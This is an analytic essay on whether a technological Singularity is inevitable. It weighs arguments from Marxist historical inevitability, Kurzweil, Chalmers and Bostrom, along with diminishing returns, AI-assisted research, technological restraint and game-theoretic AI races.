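Cohen's answer shows how an event can be inevitable and still depend on what people choose, but it doesn't show why any particular person should take part. As Widmer (2025) explains in *Max Adler's Neo-Kantian Reinvention of Marx's Notion of History*, Cohen also compared the growth of society's productive powers to that of a child, who is disposed to grow up but can't do so without help. No parent would conclude from this that feeding the child is pointless. But if the child had a million guardians, and each knew that the others would provide plenty of food, the child would grow up whether or not any one of them helped.

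Suppose that a revolution will succeed if a million workers join, and that three million are going to. Joining carries a risk of prison. A worker who cares only about whether the revolution happens has no reason to join, because it will succeed without her. The same is true of each of the others. If they all reason this way, nobody joins and there is no revolution. So if Cohen's rational workers care only about whether the revolution occurs, their rationality won't make it inevitable and might well prevent it.

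Workers who believe a revolution is inevitable can still have reasons to join it. A worker might not know how many others will join, and think her help has a small chance of being decisive. She might think it unfair to leave the risks to other people. Or she might expect a larger movement to win sooner and with less bloodshed. Marx gave a similar reason in his preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Likewise, people who can't prevent the Singularity may still be able to promote and shape it.

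The Austrian Marxist Max Adler avoided the difficulty by changing the meaning of "necessary". According to Widmer, Adler thought that the necessity of socialism comes from our moral judgement about how history *ought* to develop, and that people who make this judgement become one of the causes of what happens. This gives each of them a reason to act, but it no longer predicts that socialism will come, since people often fail to do what they ought to. The word "must" is easily used in both senses, to say that something ought to happen or that it will. When Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, he was saying that people must build one in Adler's sense, which doesn't imply that they will.

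### Breaking the pig cycle

MacIntyre (1963), in *Prediction and Politics*, asked what socialists were entitled to mean by "inevitable". He argued that even in nature, an event is inevitable only if nothing interferes. A flame at the end of a fuse will set off the gunpowder unless rain puts it out first. We predict eclipses with complete confidence because we are sure that nothing will interfere with them. We can't be so sure in human affairs, because the people whose behaviour we predict may learn of the prediction and interfere themselves.

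His example is the "pig cycle" in Britain between the two world wars. When few farmers kept pigs, pork was expensive and pig food was cheap, so many small farmers took up pig breeding at about the same time. The price of pork then fell and the price of pig food rose, so they gave up together, which made pork expensive again. An economist who knew the size of the market and the number of farmers could have predicted the next glut. But the cycle continued only because the farmers didn't see the pattern. A farmer who understood it could buy pigs when everyone else was selling, and if enough farmers did so, the cycle would end and the economist's prediction would fail.

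MacIntyre thought that capitalists had done something similar. Engels had assumed that they would never understand their own system, but they had learned to manage it through government spending, financial controls and agreements with trade unions. In 1963 he even said that slumps no longer happened, for the same reason that the pig cycle no longer did. The recessions of the 1970s and 2008 suggest that this was premature. But he also says that people may understand what governs their behaviour and still find that they have no alternative, or none that enough of them prefer. And he allows that some consequences follow however much the participants know. For example, an industrial revolution that starts with peasant labour will produce a certain class structure whatever anybody wants.

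Forecasts of the Singularity also depend on how people will behave. Kurzweil's curves describe the price of computing, which falls because companies keep paying for research and factories. Someone who believes the forecast may invest more and make it come true sooner, or may become afraid and vote for restrictions.

### When idleness is the right answer

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government has to choose between two policies, Fast and Slow, and the Singularity is certain to come under both. Under Fast, it comes in 10 years and has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Under Slow, it comes in 20 years and has a 75 per cent chance of being good. An ordinary year is worth 1 unit, a year after a good Singularity is worth 3, and a year after a bad one is worth nothing. The value of each policy is its expected total over the next hundred years.

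| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Singularity comes | 100% | 100% |
| Years until it comes | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that it is good | 60% | 75% |
| Value of the years before it | 10 × 1 = 10 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Expected value of the years after it | 90 × 0.6 × 3 = 162 | 80 × 0.75 × 3 = 180 |
| Total | 172 | 200 |

The government should choose Slow, even though its choice has no effect on whether the Singularity happens. With different numbers, Fast could be the better choice. If the extra ten years didn't improve the chance of a good outcome, Slow would be worth only 164. Slow has to raise that chance from 60 to about 63 per cent to be as good as Fast.

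The same calculation shows when there really is nothing to decide. Write V(t, k) for the value of a Singularity of kind *k* that comes at time *t*, and P(t, k | o) for the probability of that combination given option *o*, which costs C(o). Then:

EV(o) = Σ P(t, k | o) × V(t, k) − C(o)

To say that the Singularity is inevitable is to say that, for each option, the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1. This leaves open how they divide that total between early and late, or good and bad. The difference between two options, *a* and *b*, is:

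EV(a) − EV(b) = Σ [P(t, k | a) − P(t, k | b)] × V(t, k) − [C(a) − C(b)]

There are two simple ways to make the sum on the right equal zero. If every combination has the same value *v*, the sum is *v* × (1 − 1) = 0. In that case nothing of value depends on anything except whether the Singularity occurs. Or the probabilities may be the same for both options, so that every difference in square brackets is zero. In that case the date and kind are fixed as well. A mixture of the two also works. For example, the government's choice might affect only the kind of Singularity, when all that anyone cares about is the date. (The sum could also come to zero by luck, as it does if Slow has a chance of exactly 63⅓ per cent.)

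When one of these conditions holds, the lazy argument is right. The options then differ only in the money and effort they take, so the best option is the one that takes the least, which will often be to do nothing. The sick man ought not to pay a doctor who can't affect his recovery, his pain or the length of his illness.

But these conditions are very strict, and they can fail even if the Singularity's occurrence and date are fixed. If it came in 10 years under both policies, and Slow still gave it a 75 per cent chance of being good, Slow would be worth 212.5 and Fast 172. Most people who call the Singularity inevitable also think it could go well or badly, so they should reject the lazy conclusion on their own assumptions.

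The lazy argument has one more gap. An event can count as unavoidable if its probability merely stays close to 1, so the probability might be 100 per cent under one option and 99 per cent under another. If a century without a Singularity would be worth 100 units and Fast is worth 172, the one-point difference is worth 0.72 units. This is usually too small to matter, but if the value at stake were a million times larger, it might matter more than anything else on the government's agenda.

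### Passive Singularitarians

Believing that a Singularity is inevitable might make people passive even if it gives them no reason to be. More and Kurzweil (2002) discussed this danger in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. Max More was one of the earliest writers on transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limitations. He expected the Singularity to be a surge of change rather than a single moment, probably around the middle of the century. He called it highly likely but not inevitable, since it would take hard work and some luck, and a plague or a cultural rebellion might prevent it.

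More was afraid that people would treat the Singularity as a form of salvation, especially if they thought of it as the inevitable result of other people's work. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He had already noticed a "distressing number" of enthusiasts for longer life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well but hoped that medicine would cure ageing before they died.

Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology might go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity. But he thought it "essentially impossible" to halt technological progress. He said that two world wars and the Depression had hardly affected the underlying trends, and that legal or ethical obstacles were like stones in a river. These views are consistent, as the table shows, because he thought the occurrence of the Singularity was practically fixed but its kind was still open.

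More replied that he distrusted arguments for inevitability, especially when they came with a date. He agreed that people were unlikely to stop progress everywhere, but they might stop it in some places for a while, and a patient could die because a treatment came too late. He added that whether the remaining human future is 25 years or 50 affects practical decisions, such as whether to save heavily or spend nearly everything. So even if both men were right that a Singularity was coming, a difference of a few years could change what it was sensible to do.

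More's evidence that belief in the Singularity makes people passive is weak. Many people who have never heard of the Singularity don't exercise either, and he doesn't compare the two groups. Nor is it clear that the belief should make people passive, since a person of fifty who is certain that a cure for ageing will arrive in thirty years has an unusually good reason to stay healthy until then. More himself had been taking steps to extend his life since his early teens.

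The history of socialism provides somewhat better evidence. According to MacIntyre, the German Social Democrats before 1914 used their belief that socialism was inevitable to justify merely routine activity, since capitalism had to run its course before anyone could overthrow it. In Russia, the Mensheviks reasoned that their country was still at an early stage and waited for capitalism to develop. Lenin and Trotsky refused to accept this and led a revolution. But MacIntyre also says that the belief *suited* the German party's character and was acceptable to its bureaucrats. Perhaps they were already cautious and liked a theory that justified it. The Mensheviks waited because of their beliefs about when socialism would come. There are also counterexamples today, such as the AI executives who believe that superintelligence is inevitable and work hard to build it.

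People who believe a future is inevitable may be more likely to neglect what *kind* of future they get than to do nothing at all. Marx and Engels tended to think of a single new society growing in the womb of the old one. Many Marxists worked hard to bring that society about, but Jacobin reports Cohen's criticism that the metaphor led them to neglect the difficult work of deciding what a socialist society should be like. Jacobin adds that this neglect arguably had terrible consequences in the twentieth century.

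A few months after Kurzweil's exchange with More, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, made a related complaint. It accused him of defending the inevitability of ordinary technological progress, in which industry continues at the same pace and produces superintelligent machines as one more luxury. This is unfair, since Kurzweil had just written about paying attention to the ethics. But a reader who pictured the Singularity that way would probably look forward to the machines without worrying much about their motives.

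If believing in inevitability does make people lazy, that might be a reason to avoid the belief whether or not it is true. Alexander suggested this in another version of the lazy argument, which Hildebrandt considers his best. He argued that if we can't tell whether fate determines everything, it is safer to believe that we are free. If fate does determine everything, this belief is a mistake only in words, since we were always going to do whatever we do. But if it doesn't, believing in fate may lead us to neglect things that we could and should have done. Hildebrandt adds that the belief in fate might make people lazy even if it were true.

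Alexander's reasoning is less persuasive when applied to the Singularity, because mistakes in either direction do harm. Someone who spends thirty years trying to prevent an unavoidable event has wasted effort that could have gone into making it safer. MacIntyre thought that socialists had made both mistakes, sometimes trying to change what they couldn't and sometimes accepting what they could have changed. Avoiding both requires finding out what is fixed. Alexander's argument is still a good reason to require strong evidence before giving up on an option that matters.

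### Predicting one's own choice

Cohen's rational workers raise one last difficulty. Each is rational and can follow Cohen's reasoning, so each can predict that she will join the revolution. Can she still decide whether to join?

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought there was no point in deciding about what will happen anyway. He held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". To deliberate between two options is to treat each of them as something one might do. If a woman is already certain that she will take the first, then as far as she is concerned the second is no longer open, and she has nothing to compare. Levi went further, and held that she can't consistently assign any probability to her own choice while she is still making it.

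That seems too strong. A woman offered a better job at twice her salary may be almost sure that she will accept it, and still read the contract before she signs. If she finds an intolerable clause, she will turn the job down. Her prediction was a guess about where her reasons would lead, and it was sensible to make it before she had finished examining them. The Stoics could say something similar about fate. As Hildebrandt explains on their behalf, a choice can be open to a person, in the sense that only her own nature stands in the way, even if what she would choose was always settled.

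Levi was right about the more limited point that a prediction of one's own choice can't be a reason for making it. The woman can't argue that she should accept the job because she is going to. She expects to accept it only because she thinks the offer is good. If she learns that it isn't, she no longer has a reason to accept it or to expect that she will.

The head of an AI company might say, "We are going to build a superhuman machine, so there is no point in asking whether we should." If she means that her competitors will build one whatever she does, she is predicting what other people will do. She may be right, and she can then ask how her own choice would affect the date and the kind of machine. But if she means that her own company will build one, she is predicting her own decision and using that prediction as an excuse for not deciding. The same goes for anyone who says that humanity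 will build one. That prediction is about what all of us, including the speaker, will decide, so there are no competitors to point to.

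## How strong an inevitability the arguments support

The Singularity is unavoidable only if it would happen whatever the people who might prevent it chose to do. The best-known arguments do not establish this. Ray Kurzweil extends a trend, the philosopher David Chalmers reasons from what people will be able to build, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, makes a conjecture about technology in general. Their conclusions are inevitable in different senses, and most depend on people continuing to do what they are doing now.

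### Kurzweil's cascade of curves

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that his law of accelerating returns proves the Singularity is inevitable, not just likely. He expects that by 2029 a machine will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Kurzweil accepts the obvious objection that no technology improves exponentially for ever. As Fisher and Severini explain in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he thinks each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. In his account, a new technology then takes over and begins a steeper curve, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes, and this "cascade" of S-curves produces steady exponential growth. Kurzweil traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the Singularity our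 destiny.

The cascade continues only while there is another curve to move to. Suppose computing needs five more of these moves before the Singularity, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening in time. The chance that all five happen in time is only 59 per cent. Earlier successes are a good reason to expect the next move, but they don't guarantee that all five will happen.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that the whole cascade may be the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. It is hard to settle this by looking at the data, for a mathematical reason. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

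growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

Here *x* is the present level, *L* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate at the start. When *x* is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of *r*, although fewer than seven doublings remain. When *x* is 10 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, and just over three doublings remain. A trend can therefore look exponential until shortly before it stops.

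People have made this mistake before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model that implied an infinite world population by 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion. Forecasters who prefer S-curves make mistakes too. Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

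Even a perfectly reliable trend wouldn't show that the Singularity is unavoidable, because a trend shows only what happens while people keep behaving as they have been. Kurzweil's remark that two world wars and the Depression hardly affected the trend is better evidence, since it concerns a period when conditions changed greatly. But those wars were not attempts to stop computing, and wartime governments paid for some of the first electronic computers. His law supports at most the conclusion that computing will keep getting cheaper if people keep investing and a new technology always takes over when the old one reaches its limits. It doesn't establish whether cheap computing will bring superhuman intelligence.

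### Chalmers's argument from capacity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, did not rely on hardware trends, because he thought that finding the right software was the bigger problem. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

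1. Unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, then unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as defeaters.

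Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it will be living on such a planet, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepts that this raises doubts and relies mainly on the brain simulation argument.

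The second premise requires AI to be made by a method that people can easily improve. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't such a method because, as Chalmers says, getting better at it wouldn't make our babies geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it cleverer either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers thinks that even a simulated brain would help them find a method they could improve.

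The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers bases it on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps the machines are a hundred times as intelligent as the original human designers. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach AI++.

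The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and criticized it in a blog post that the IEET reposted. He took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion empty. The published definition is narrower. For instance, if humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater, so Chalmers has to argue against it, and he does.

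However, his definition leaves plenty of room for choice. Two of his three examples of defeaters, disinclination and active prevention, are things people might choose. His conclusion is therefore that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries unless a disaster prevents it or people choose not to build it. So humanity as a whole could avoid it even if every premise is true. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent the Singularity, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will.

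He considers the reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create more intelligent machines would make the Singularity inevitable. He accepts that this may be right if that machine is the first AI+. If it isn't, other machines may be able to control it. So the Singularity might *become* inevitable when someone switches on such a machine, but that is no reason to think it is inevitable now.

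Prinz (2013) says that on Chalmers's view AI++ is "likely, but not quite inevitable", and objects that the argument proves too much, because a better argument for the Singularity also gives more reason to expect a defeater. He borrows Bostrom's simulation argument to show this. If civilizations tend to become superintelligent, they will probably run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them.

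Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations, leave most of them unobserved, and collect the statistics afterwards. They would have little to fear from what happened inside. He and Prinz are both guessing about the motives of beings they know nothing about, so neither guess should carry much weight. Prinz's suggestion that disease, environmental damage or weapons may wipe us out first is stronger. Chalmers can accept it, since he claimed only that there will be a Singularity if nothing like that happens.

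### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is roughly that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Superintelligence, if possible, is presumably one of these capabilities.

The proviso is about technological development in general. If the world permanently banned superhuman machines but kept inventing medicines and spacecraft, development would not have ceased, so the conjecture implies that someone would still build the machines eventually. This is a stronger inevitability than Chalmers's, because a decision against one technology is not enough to escape it. But the conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a ban that lasts ten thousand years.

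Evidence for the conjecture is also hard to find, because it fits every technology people have developed and every one they haven't developed yet. A ban might fail in any given century, but the chance of failure could shrink if each century of successful enforcement made the next easier. A government with very good surveillance might achieve that. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom himself makes the arrival of "posthumanity" depend on two conditions, that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thinks both are likely but doesn't claim that either is certain.

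### Diminishing returns

Someone at a talk in Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" is a teacher better than any now living. Since teachers can train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and a human brain can learn only so much. It is an open question whether machine intelligence has similar limits.

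In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued that a singularity is probably not inevitable. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. He argued that speed alone would not produce it, because a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. Being good at a task also doesn't make a system good at improving itself, and people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning. Walsh also expected later improvements to be smaller than earlier ones, a possibility Chalmers had already considered. If one generation of machines gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

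Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, and cites evidence from other fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on chip research, which became eighteen times less productive over that period. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

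Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that the fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one example, from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it concerns the ability to design things, which isn't the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

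These are good criticisms, and Chalmers has admitted that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. His best reply is that speed and numbers might account for much of a machine's superiority. A machine that did in one second what took hundreds of brilliant people five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if none of its thoughts was cleverer than theirs. Walsh's dog example doesn't answer this, because the project's scientists could already do physics.

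It also matters whether diminishing returns would prevent the Singularity or only slow it down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a way to think about this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. The *elasticity* is the percentage by which researchers would speed up further improvements if efficiency were 1 per cent higher, with the same number of people and the same computers. If the elasticity is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is lower, growth slows down, and if it is higher, growth keeps speeding up by itself, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

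The table shows what this means for efficiency that starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, if the elasticity never changes.

| Elasticity | Time until efficiency is a thousand times greater |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years |
| 1 | 7 years |
| 1.5 | Just under 2 years |

In the last case, efficiency would become infinite after two years, so something would stop it first. In the first case, returns diminish sharply and there is no explosion, yet efficiency still eventually passes every finite level. So diminishing returns don't necessarily keep machines from becoming superhuman. That would take returns that diminish as severely as in the 10, 5, 2.5 series, or some other limit. Walsh and Thorstad give good reasons to doubt that the Singularity will be sudden, and therefore to doubt claims that it is bound to come within a few years, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will come in the next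 few centuries.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

When Walsh wrote, AI systems did nothing to improve themselves, and he could say that every improvement in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, came from people's hard work. That claim is now out of date, because AI systems write much of the code in AI laboratories.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make further improvements easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI systems, which can then help with the research. To get the total elasticity, one adds the strengths of the two loops:

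total = (effect of algorithms on further improvement) + (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) × (effect of AI capabilities on further improvement)

Suppose these effects are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, which are invented numbers. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would slow down if nobody added more researchers or computers. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, the last number would rise to 1, the total would be 1.2, and progress would speed up by itself. A modest change in how useful the systems are can therefore determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

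Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a gain of one point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They say the estimate is rough.

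People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which is one reason for caution. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, examines a report by the AI company Anthropic and mentions METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys about this. It also criticizes Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

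Anthropic's experience offers evidence on both sides. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share of the company's code written by its model Claude at 80 per cent, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it at over 90 per cent. Both also report that human code review now slows the company down. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a machine did nine-tenths of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would get only ten times faster. Since writing code is only part of AI research, the effect on research as a whole should be smaller.

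Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, because it sees no sign of the curves flattening. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve with three or four doublings left would have slowed by only about a tenth, which would be hard to notice in data as noisy as measurements of AI. But three or four more doublings might be enough to matter.

Recent results have weakened some of the older objections. Walsh thought that progress in learning algorithms was neither rapid nor easy, but the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is now METR's "time horizon", which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks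 that an AI system completes half the time. Neither result is decisive, because the first is mainly the work of human researchers with ever more computers and, as Walsh noted, exponential growth on one scale is only steady growth on another. But it is no longer reasonable to say, as one of Chalmers's critics did, that existing AI shows that human-level AI is far off.

The objection that ideas get harder to find has held up better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithms has historically depended on a growing supply of computing, and shortages of power or money may slow that growth. They also show that Good was wrong to say an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines, because that happens only if the feedback is strong enough. So far, the feedback doesn't seem to be that strong.

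### Forecasts and views of history

Fisher and Severini think that both "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" overrate the technical evidence. According to them, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold technology back. They say that nobody can scientifically prove an answer to any of these questions. The strongest transformationalists have to be certain of all three answers, which requires "a sort of faith in technology".

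Fisher and Severini are right that claims covering centuries depend on a view of history. Kurzweil and Modis looked at much the same data and disagreed about what sort of curve history follows, and no experiment will settle their disagreement. But Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the whole dispute this way. Whether one more point on the index makes research 9 or 15 per cent more productive is an ordinary empirical question. Better data could answer it, and the answer would help to show whether an explosion is likely soon. A prediction of the Singularity depends less on a view of history the nearer its date is.

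Forecasts can serve as a check on certainty, since most forecasters don't claim to be certain. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within a century. The survey predates modern language models, so it is not much use for predicting dates. Its answers are also likely to be biased towards belief, if Fisher and Severini are right about surveys of this sort. The more recent survey in the set Bostrom relied on had a response rate of only 31 per cent, and people who think human-level AI is a silly idea are presumably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Even so, the typical respondent in the 2016 survey left a one in ten chance that human-level AI would not arrive within a century, and its arrival is only the first premise of Chalmers's argument.

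A very confident forecast wouldn't show that the Singularity is unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will agree to stop it this century. She gives the Singularity a 2 per cent chance of happening if they do and a 90 per cent chance if they don't. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 90, or about 81 per cent. She believes that governments could almost certainly prevent it but probably won't try. Someone who read only the overall forecast might conclude that there was little anyone could do.

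### Technologies that people have given up

Chalmers's defeaters matter little unless people sometimes decline to develop a technology they could have. Borretti thinks they often do. He answers the argument that AI is too valuable to give up by pointing to nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere" despite its benefits.

That is an exaggeration. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is building many new reactors. But some countries have given it up. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although they still worked and the country had recently lost most of its Russian gas. Sweden's parliament resolved after a 1980 referendum to close every reactor by 2010. The country closed two early, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements, and six reactors are still running. People can evidently reject a valuable technology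 for decades, but no one has got the whole world to reject nuclear power, and some who rejected it have changed their minds.

Human cloning is a more complete case of restraint. In 1996 scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. In 2018 scientists in China reported cloning monkeys by a similar method, which suggests that human cloning is probably feasible. Yet thirty years after Dolly's birth there is no confirmed case of a cloned person, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. Anyone who argued in 1997 that human cloning was possible and so would inevitably happen by now would have been wrong.

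However, people have given up human cloning nearly everywhere partly because hardly anyone wants a cloned baby very much. It would bring little profit and no military advantage, and most people find the idea repellent. Nuclear power is valuable, and some countries still use it. To prevent superintelligence, everyone would have to give up a technology that would be extremely valuable to whoever controlled it, since a single project might be enough to build it. The record shows that feasible technologies are not inevitable within a few decades, but not that people could give up superintelligence for good.

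Cloning also illustrates a gap in Bostrom's conjecture. People may already have the capability to clone a human being, or could easily acquire it, but they don't use it. Likewise, a civilization might know how to build a superintelligence and not build one, in which case the Singularity would not happen.

### How many people would have to stop

In his best argument, Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He says that in practice only two companies are at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, and that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. By his account, they use the same methods, and so few people know how to do the work that the same ones keep moving from company to company. He adds that only America and China are in the race.

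His general point is sound, though counting only two companies leaves out at least Google. If only a handful of companies in two countries can advance AI, a fairly small group of people acting together could avoid the Singularity, unlike the discovery of calculus. A few enormous data centres are also much easier to monitor than all of Europe's mathematicians would have been.

The number of people who would have to hold back seems likely to grow as training becomes cheaper. If the computing needed for today's best systems fell as fast as it has for GPT-2, a system that costs 100 billion dollars to train now would cost about 140 million in seven years, which many companies and nearly every government could afford. This calculation is crude, since the same rate of progress may not apply to larger systems, and matching today's best systems is not the same as surpassing them. Borretti's argument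 is therefore strong against the claim that superintelligence will arrive in the next five or ten years whatever we do, but much weaker against the claim that it will arrive in the next hundred.

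## Inevitable for each actor, avoidable for all together

The few companies that can advance AI could delay the Singularity together, but none could do so alone, because the others would carry on. Vinge thought competition would defeat any restraint. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued similarly that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would favour the dangerous kind.

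Whether he was right depends on what the competitors stand to gain and lose, which a simple game can show.

### A race between two companies

Two companies, North and South, are each trying to build the first superhuman machine, and each can go fast or slowly. The winner gets a prize worth 100 units. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each company loses 20 units. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one goes fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if both go slowly, 30 per cent if one goes fast, and 40 per cent if both do.

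If both go slowly, North can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 43 units. If only North goes fast, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 50. The table shows North's expected units in each case, and South's are the same with the names reversed.

| | South slow | South fast |
|---|---|---|
| North slow | 43 | 8 |
| North fast | 50 | 22 |

North and South each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and get 22 each, although they would have got 43 each if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

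Neither North nor South can prevent a race to the machine on its own, because the other company will go fast anyway. A race here means that at least one of them goes fast, so they can avoid it only if both go slowly. North would still reduce the chance of a disaster from 40 to 30 per cent by going slowly alone.

Now suppose each company would lose 100 units instead of 20 in a disaster, perhaps because its owners expect to be among the victims. Everything else stays the same.

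| | South slow | South fast |
|---|---|---|
| North slow | 35 | −16 |
| North fast | 26 | −10 |

North now does best by copying South. It prefers to go slowly if South does, and goes fast only to avoid being left behind. This is called an assurance game because each player would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. North should go slowly if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that South will.

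Both companies may still end up going fast in the assurance game, but a race can't be predicted from the payoffs alone, because the result depends on what each company expects of the other. Calling the race inevitable there assumes that the companies distrust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are enough to predict a race, so "inevitable" is a reasonable description as long as nobody changes them.

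If each company stood to lose more than 160 units in a disaster, going slowly would be the better choice even against a rival that went fast. This is a problem for Vinge, because governments in deadly fear of the Singularity would presumably expect to lose a great deal in a disaster, and so would have no reason to race. Borretti argues similarly against the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. If Americans can understand why building it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither side has an interest in destroying itself.

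However, both sides have to be afraid. If North would lose 100 units in a disaster but South only 20, South will go fast whatever North does, and North will go fast because South does. One competitor who thinks the danger is small can start a race that the other doesn't want. This is more likely with more competitors. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 90 per cent for two competitors and 36 per cent for twenty.

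### What verification changes

In the assurance game, verification may be enough. If inspectors can convince each company that the other is going slowly, neither has a reason to speed up.

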